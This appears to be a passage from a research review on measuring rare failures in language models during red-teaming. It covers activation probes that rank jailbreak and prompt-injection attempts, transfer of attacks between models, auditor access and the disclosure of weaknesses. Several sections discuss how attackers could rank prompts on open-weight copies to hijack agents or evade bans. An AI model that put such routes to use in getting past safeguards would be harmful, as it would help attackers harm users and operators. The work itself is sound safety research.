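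In experiments by Berrada and colleagues, choosing tests this way reduced the error in the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random choice. They estimated the model's average loss on text classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or spotting hate speech. Their 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time, so they were somewhat too narrow. A failure rate of 1% is harder to estimate than average loss, because most tests then add nothing to the sum.

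The method did badly for one model on a sentiment dataset that turned out to have many wrong labels. Reweighting corrects for how the prompts were chosen but not for the judge's errors. If a judge marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, the estimated rate in the example pool rises from 1.09% to about 2.08%, whether the tester picks prompts by score or at random. Rechecking apparent successes matters most in the low-scoring group, where each one has a large weight in the estimate.

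*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* makes further use of a model's predictions, which in red-teaming could be the probe's own scores. Suppose the scores average 1.2% over the whole pool but 1.5% in the reweighted sample. The sample then happens to contain too many prompts that the probe considers promising, so the tester lowers the estimated rate by some fraction $\lambda$ of the 0.3-point difference:

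$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\left(y_m - \lambda(s_m - \bar{s})\right)$$

Here $s_m$ is the score of the tested prompt and $\bar{s}$ is the average score over the pool. The estimate stays unbiased if the tester fixes $\lambda$ in advance. When the scores and outcomes vary by similar amounts, a $\lambda$ of 1 helps if the two estimates in the formula have a correlation above 0.5, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 helps if the correlation is above 0.25. The method beat existing ones on tables of numerical data and on images, and its confidence intervals reached their stated reliability with fewer labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues did not test it on language models.

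The tester could also skip the weights and average the probe's scores over the pool. This estimate is stable, but any systematic error in the probe biases it.

### Harder tasks for coding agents

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, shows how large the bias can be. It compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten agent benchmarks. None of the methods read activations. The method that found the most failures overall used a language model to rate several aspects of each task's difficulty, then ran the tasks with the highest total ratings first.

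On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, they chose 100 tasks by each method and compared the results with each agent's record on the full set. The figures are medians over 13 agents:

| Method | Failures found in 100 tasks | Error in the estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.4 | 3.3 points |
| Difficulty ratings | 53.0 | 25.8 points |
| Cycling through categories of task | 29.0 | 1.8 points |

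Selecting tasks by difficulty rating nearly doubled the number of failures found, which also made the estimated success rate far too low. The typical agent failed 27.2% of all the tasks but 53.0% of the selected ones. Reweighting could not have corrected this, because the method always picks the same 100 tasks and never the other 400. Across all ten benchmarks, random choice estimated the success rate significantly better than any of the six difficulty-based methods.

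Cycling through categories, such as the software project and the length of the task, gave the best estimates on five of the ten benchmarks. It can also give poor estimates, because a sample with equal numbers from each category may not resemble the whole benchmark. On a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice.

The gain in failures found was also smaller for the same spending, because difficult tasks take longer to run and so cost more. The 100 tasks with the highest ratings cost $80 to run, while 100 random ones cost $45. For $80, a tester could run about 178 random tasks and find about 49 failures, four fewer than among the 100 highest-rated tasks. Adversarial prompts for agents may have the same problem if the ones that work also lead to longer runs.

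### The chance that a random input causes a failure

A failure rate of 1% can mean that the model always fails on 1% of prompts, or that it fails 1% of the time on every prompt. In the example pool, each prompt either caused a failure or didn't. When a model picks its words at random, each prompt $x$ has its own probability of failure, $r(x)$, and the overall rate is the average of $r(x)$ over the prompts. A tester may want that average or $r(x)$ for a particular prompt. Researchers have developed separate methods for estimating each when the probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

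Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model will choose a particular next token when given random text. They used eight kinds of random text and three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. They always took the model's top choice for the next token, so only the input was random. They first measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and these lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

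The importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then reweight the results. The alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the rare event. The better of its two versions splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that $n$ real activations yield $n^2$ artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

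Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by recombined activations. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which makes it at least as hard as red-teaming. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a given output, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of how likely that output is.

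*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the ranking of these methods depended on how Wu and Hilton scored them. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The scoring rule could not handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

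Parulekar and Liu replaced the rule with one that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also added a method that works on activations and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. When the rule penalised both kinds of error about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on two of the models and tied with recombined activations on the third. When the rule penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

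So activations may help estimate the rate of rare failures as well as rank prompts. But these experiments concern single tokens and very small models, and a judge's verdict on a long response is much more complicated.

### The chance that one prompt fails

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept each prompt fixed and varied the response. They sent 313 plain harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 random responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

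Judge errors could explain some of this increase, since a judge that mistook one safe response in 10,000 for a harmful one would flag 63% of the requests. Olmo's low figure suggests the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses, so most of Llama's increase is probably real.

Generating 10,000 responses for every prompt is impractical, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the responses. They shifted the model's activations to make it less safe, sampled responses from this altered model, and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 40 of 1,000 responses are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0025, the estimated chance of a harmful response from the original model is 40 × 0.0025 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling and required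 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

The altered model has to produce the same variety of failures as the original. If it nearly always fails in one way, the estimate will usually leave out the other ways and will occasionally be far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A ranking that almost never selects a new attack family has the same problem. The researchers adjust the model's parameters to make the event more common, and limit the adjustment when the importance weights become unstable. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation for training. The test used simple events that the researchers could verify, such as whether certain tokens appeared in the text.

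*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses activations without altering the model. It generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by their activations. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, however improbable the group is, and the method weights each response to keep the total correct. As with LURE, a poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

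Precision depends heavily on how the responses are grouped. In a test with a small story-writing model, where about one story in 80,000 was toxic, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs, while the best groupings based on activations did so in 3% to 9%. On three harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 responses each, the estimates differed from a brute-force figure by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. This comparison is preliminary because it covers only three requests, with five runs of each. With grouping, a tester who later adopts a broader definition of harm can also judge the same responses again, whereas the altered model may never have produced the newly included kinds of response.

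An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

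When a model receives a million prompts, much of the risk can come from the few most likely to make it fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller test to predict how likely those few are to cause a failure. They measure this likelihood, which they call the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a random sample, then extend the trend in the ten highest values to larger numbers of prompts.

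Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that $-\log Q(n)$ should shrink by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold, where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more falls of a third bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast elicitation probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

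Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models with machine-written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the requests did so 72% of the time.

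Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A smaller experiment sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

A tester can't use the top of a ranking in this method, because the ten highest values must come from a random sample of prompts. A probe could still reduce the work if the tester drew 10,000 prompts at random, scored them all, and sampled repeatedly only from those with the highest scores, since the forecast doesn't use the rest. If the probe missed some of the worst prompts, the forecast would probably be too low. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that the tester stop sampling from a prompt once its early responses make it unlikely to be among the ten.

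### What the estimates assume about users

Each estimate applies to a particular set of prompts, and users may send different ones:

| Method | What it estimates | Assumption about users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and LURE | Share of the pool that would succeed | They resemble the pool |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Chance that a random input produces a given token | They follow the chosen distribution, in these tests one that draws each token independently |
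| Angell and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Chance that one prompt leads to a failure | Someone sends exactly that prompt |
| Jones and colleagues | Risk from the worst of many prompts | They come from the same distribution as the test prompts |

Angell and colleagues also made forecasts for unseen prompts, under the same assumption as Jones and colleagues. They estimated the risk for 30% of their reworded requests and used those estimates to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every unseen request had a rewording among the 30%. Forecasts could be much less accurate for requests that aren't rewordings of ones already tested.

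A red team's pool consists almost entirely of attacks, so the 1.09% in the example is not the rate at which users would see failures in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, a developer can draw the pool from real traffic, then rank, test and reweight it in the same way. The failure rate would be far lower, so the low-scoring prompts would account for even more of the uncertainty.

A failure rate is harder to estimate for attackers because they change their prompts in response to what the model does. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and left it to later work to study what happens when the kind of prompt changes. Prompts that use a technique invented after the test had no chance of being selected, so no weighting of the results can account for them.

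## Does the ranking help attackers as much as testers?

An attacker who could rank prompts by the target model's activations would need fewer tries to find one that works, so publishing a ranking tool might do harm. The argument that it would combines four claims:

1. Attackers can read the activations of the models they want to attack.
2. Ranking takes less effort than the methods attackers already have.
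3. Prompts that work on one model also work on others, including closed ones.
4. Releasing the tool lets attackers do something they couldn't do without it.

Each claim is true in some situations, but they are seldom all true at once. Attackers can read everything inside an open-weight model, but they can usually remove its refusals too, and then they don't need jailbreaks. Ranking prompts would help them more against a well-defended closed model, but they can't read its activations. The argument is strongest for AI agents that a company runs on an open-weight model, because the attacker can study an exact copy of the model.

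### Who can read activations

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access between seeing only a model's outputs and having all of its parameters. Ranking needs an intermediate level, called grey-box access in the paper, because the tester only has to read activations.

Developers can read their own models' activations, and anyone with enough hardware can read those of an open-weight model. Outside evaluators of a closed model get whatever access the developer grants. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, that meant the model's outputs and limited documentation. Its ordinary users see only the outputs.

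The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because developers may have reached those scores earlier with private models.

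For cyberattacks, the gap is somewhat wider. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer open model.

These figures compare models' capabilities, not their resistance to attack. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, and it notes that people with a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. Someone who wants harmful help from such a model therefore has little reason to rank jailbreaks. Jailbreaking a closed model would add only the capabilities that open models have not yet matched. Those capabilities could still matter a lot, since two closed models released in April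 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen.

Removing refusals from a private copy doesn't help an attacker who wants to hijack someone else's agent with hidden instructions. But if that agent runs on an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker can collect labels and train a probe on a copy without anyone noticing. Qin and colleagues' results on Qwen3 8B suggest that such a probe could help, because the injections their probes flagged worked much more often than injections in general. The company that operates the agent can run the same tests first and add filters that the attacker's copy doesn't have.

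### What ranking adds to an attack

In the pool of 10,000 prompts, 200 would work, so an attacker who tries them at random needs about 50 attempts to find one. The ranking assumed earlier puts 80 of those 200 in the top 500. The success rate there is 16%, so an attacker who starts with those prompts should need about six attempts.

Scoring also takes computation. If scoring a prompt takes 0.13 times as much as a full test, scoring the whole pool takes as much as 1,300 tests, far more than the 50 random attempts. The attacker would do better to score prompts in batches of 200 and try the top ten from each. Including batches in which all ten fail, this takes the equivalent of about 38 tests per success, only a quarter less than random attempts.

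Even that saving assumes that the attacker already has a trained probe. Running 500 random tests to train one would produce about ten successes, and an attacker who needs only one working prompt could stop at the first. Building a probe from scratch makes sense for someone who wants many successes, usually a tester. An attacker gains more from a probe or labels that someone else has produced.

Ranking could help more when attempts are limited. Developers of closed models can monitor use and ban accounts. If a developer bans an attacker after ten attempts, a 2% success rate per attempt gives the attacker an 18% chance of at least one success. At a 16% success rate, the chance is 83%. However, an outside attacker would have to rank prompts using a different model's activations. If that raised the success rate only to 3%, the chance would be 26%.

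Attackers can also choose what to try first without using activations. For example, trying attack methods in order of their past success rates worked well against GPT-5.2. A ranking by activations would have to do better than that to give attackers a new advantage.

Some evidence suggests that access to a model's internals helps attackers. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were white-box attacks developed on open models. Those attacks used the open models' internals to write new prompts, which is more powerful than ranking existing ones. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) found that probe scores cut the search time of one automated attack by up to 72% per round, though on the two smaller models, reversing the score hardly changed how often the attack succeeded.

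### Attacks that carry over

An attacker who can't read a closed model's activations could rank prompts on an open-weight model and try the highest-ranked ones on the closed model. How well this works depends on transfer, which is how often a prompt that works on one model also works on another.

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the prompt-injection contest and reran them on its 13 models and two others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar test on older models acting as web agents, measuring the share of tasks hijacked on one model that were also hijacked on another.

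| Model on which the attack first worked | Model on which it was tried again | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of the other models | 44% to 81% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | More vulnerable models | 25% to 64% |
| GPT-5 | Other web agents, on average | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | Other web agents, on average | 39.1% |

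In both tests, attacks that worked on a well-defended model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on a weak model seldom worked on the best-defended ones. An attacker who ranks prompts on an open-weight model usually has attacks that worked on a weak model. The prompts most likely to transfer are those that worked on closed models, where the attacker can't use a probe.

The figures for Opus come from only 44 attacks, and the transfer rates may be inflated because contestants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on others. Many attacks were also unreliable on the model where they first worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so a transfer rate of 44% is not far below what some attacks achieve on their original target.

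If open-weight models become harder to attack, the attacks that still work on them will probably transfer better to closed models. Raschka's 93-day gap in capability doesn't indicate when that might happen, because capability was only weakly related to resistance to attack in the contest.

#### Similar models and repeated training

Similar models tend to share weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open-weight models, with ten responses per prompt. They called two models similar if harmless prompts that had similar activations in one model also had similar activations in the other. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, but none of the very similar pairs shared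 only a few. An outside attacker can't measure this similarity for a closed model, because that requires the model's activations.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much chance during training affects which jailbreaks work on a model. They used three base models for each of 25 sets of training data, each model trained with a different random seed. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

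A prompt counted as reliable on a model if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another 75.0% of the time if the two shared a base model. The figure was 60.9% if the base models came from separate training runs on the same data, and 58.7% if the data differed too. So repeating the training run changed a model's weaknesses substantially, and changing the data as well made little further difference.

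The 90% threshold makes transfer look weaker than it was. Chang and colleagues also found that the tenth of prompts that worked most often on each model worked only about 8% less often on a model trained on different data. But all the models were small and nearly all used the same safety data, so prompts probably transfer less well between different companies' models. Their judge also counted any response that was not a refusal as a success, and it missed many refusals. The judge put the average success rate at 53%, but a check against human labels reduced it to 28%.

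A probe is much harder to transfer than a prompt because its weights refer to one model's activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a related result for attacks built directly from one model's internal vectors, which almost never worked on other models, even those that used vectors of the same length. An attacker can therefore try a probe's highest-ranked prompts on a closed model, but can't use the probe to score prompts there.

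### Different tasks for testers and attackers

A ranking's blind spots harm testers more than attackers, because a tester has to find many weaknesses, while an attacker can stop after the first success. In the earlier example, a tester who ran only the top 500 prompts missed 38 of the 40 successes from a new attack family.

Finding 80 successes also gives the developer only limited protection if the fixes block only those exact prompts. The pool would still contain 120 working prompts, and an attacker choosing at random would need about 83 attempts to find one, up from 50. To make attacks much harder, the developer has to fix the weakness that a group of prompts shares.

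Testing first gives the developer an advantage over an attacker who later uses the same ranking. The developer has already fixed the weaknesses that the top 500 prompts exposed, so an attacker who starts at the top of the list would fail 500 times. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because attackers will have different prompts and can retrain their probes. But it is a good reason to let testers use a new ranking tool before it is published.

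Testers also keep the labels from earlier rounds. Someone attacking a closed model can get labels only by sending it prompts, which the developer may notice. The labels become less useful when the developer trains a new base model. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen even if the developer used exactly the same data, and that giving the existing base model another round of the same safety training would reduce the labels' usefulness less.

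The developer of a closed model can retrain it, put a filter around it or withdraw it. AISI points out that developers of open-weight models permanently lose the ability to withdraw the model, control who uses it or monitor private copies. A probe trained on a released version will also keep working on that version, because its activations never change. Test results can help the developer improve the next version and help companies add filters around their own copies, but they can't repair the copies attackers already have.

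### White-box access for auditors

Outside testers of closed models, like attackers, usually can't read activations. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need white-box access. An auditor who sees only outputs can show that a failure exists by finding an example, but no finite number of tests can rule out other failures without further assumptions. Such an auditor also can't test a model separately from the filters around it, so the model may appear safe only because a filter is catching its unsafe responses.

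An auditor might want to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern, but white-box access also allows training a classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence than the answers alone could give that the model won't adapt to that information.

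The main objection is that auditors could leak the model or the developer's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

- Auditors could run their analyses through an interface on the developer's servers, without being able to copy the parameters.
- They could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.
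- Contracts and laws could impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk for some secrets, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

Ranking would need only a restricted form of this access. An auditor could send the developer a pool of 10,000 prompts and the code for training a probe, and receive 10,000 scores. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, sending one activation per prompt would hand over about 41 million numbers. The scores reveal far less about the model. But the developer would see the prompts and could train the model to refuse them without fixing the underlying weakness, so the auditor should withhold some prompts for a separate test.

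*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, arguing that every audit should have at least this because testing outputs shows how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, especially for ranking. An auditor can use activations to choose the prompts, but the finding is still an unsafe response, which anyone with ordinary access to the model can try to reproduce.

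### What each safeguard would prevent

Goodfire, the company whose interface supplied features to the 2025 prototype, says in an undated statement that it removed features associated with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also says that it filters what users send and receive, and that it reviews safety researchers' requests for access to the removed features.

Removing features makes misuse harder for people who have to rely on the interface. It does little against someone who can run the open-weight model privately, because probes usually work at least as well on raw activations. It also removes some of the information that testers are most likely to need, so the access route for researchers is important. The removal may have been incomplete, because devinajain595196 describes the prototype's dashboard as displaying features about harmful instructions and harm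 to others, though the team may have had special access.

For the prototype, devinajain595196 proposed giving users different levels of access and reviewing logs periodically. Users would have to register their research questions before getting full access, and a filter would stop the tool from producing ready-to-use attacks. The team would report any weakness to the model's developer and allow 90 days for coordinated disclosure.

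Most of these measures work only if the tool runs on a server that its owners control. Anyone who has the code can run a copy without the logs, and the prototype's code already appears to be in a public repository.

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful features | Reading or changing those features through the interface | Training a probe on a downloaded model |
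| Filtering inputs and outputs | Producing harmful text through the service | Running a private copy |
| Approving users or setting levels of access | Use by strangers | Misuse by an approved user, or use of copied code |
| Logging use | Misusing the service without leaving a record | A single misuse before anyone reads the log |
| Waiting 90 days before publication | Learning of a weakness from the report before the developer can fix it | Finding it independently, or attacking old copies of an open-weight model |
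| Withholding trained probes and labels | Ranking prompts without doing any tests first | Collecting new labels |
| Withholding working prompts | Copying a known attack | Writing a new one |

Researchers can publish their methods and results without publishing the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environments but withheld most of the attack texts. The 95 attacks they published had worked on the open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Each partner developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States received all the data. Other researchers can ask for an evaluation on the full set.

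This arrangement greatly limits what attackers can copy, but it may leave developers unaware of attacks on their competitors' models. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, so the developers of those models have good reason to ask for the evaluation even though they don't receive the prompts.

Chang and colleagues released their models and the labels for each prompt, but identified the prompts by number and source without including their text. This probably offers only partial protection, because all the prompts come from published collections and readers may be able to match the numbers to the text. Even then, a list of prompts that work on the released models, which are small research models, would be of limited use to an attacker.

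### Reporting a weakness to several developers

The 90-day period comes from coordinated disclosure, a computer security practice in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a system for reporting flaws in AI, traces the practice back about three decades. It finds that existing arrangements offer little precedent for many problems specific to machine learning, and that coordination is especially difficult when one flaw affects several AI systems.

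Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, which makes them harder to disclose safely. If a prompt affects five companies, telling only one leaves the other four exposed. Telling all five increases the chance of a leak, and the companies may need different amounts of time to respond. A tester could first rerun the prompt on other models and contact only the developers whose models fail. The tester's report should describe the shared weakness and give several examples, because a developer who receives only one prompt may block little more than its exact wording.

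A deadline can't ensure that everyone using an open-weight model gets the fix, because some people will keep using the old version after the developer releases a safer one. A public report will help attackers target those people, but it will also warn companies to add their own filters. Before publishing working prompts, the tester should probably give the main companies using the model a chance to add those filters.

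### What to publish

Publishing methods and data would let other researchers check whether ranking works, which nobody has yet done in a full trial with a fixed testing budget. Without them, outsiders can't tell a useful probe from one that recognises a few familiar templates. Open-weight models make much of this research possible, and AISI says some of its own work on model transparency depends on them. In the same article, AISI warns that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a permanent risk of misuse. The article mentions safeguards at several stages, from training to controlling access, but gives no rules for publishing red-teaming tools.

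Keeping the method secret would achieve little, because anyone who can record a model's activations can build a linear probe with standard software. Attackers would save more work with the results of earlier testing, namely the working prompts, the labels showing which prompts succeeded, and any probe trained on those labels. A probe for a closed model is useless to people who can't read the model's activations, but it could become dangerous if the weights leaked. If the developer also uses the probe as a filter in deployment, publishing it would help attackers write prompts that avoid detection.

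The case for restriction is therefore strongest for a trained probe that works on an open-weight model many companies use in agents. Anyone could run the probe immediately, and the developer couldn't recall the probe or the model. Researchers could publish the training code, the total number of successes and the results on held-out attack families, but give the probe only to approved testers. This would slow an attacker who lacks the skill or patience to collect labels, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

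Publishing labelled prompts should become less risky once a closed model is no longer in use. Developers could then release the prompts with their outcomes, which would provide the success labels that public datasets lack. They should first test the prompts on current models and withhold any that still work, because many weaknesses persist from one training run to the next.
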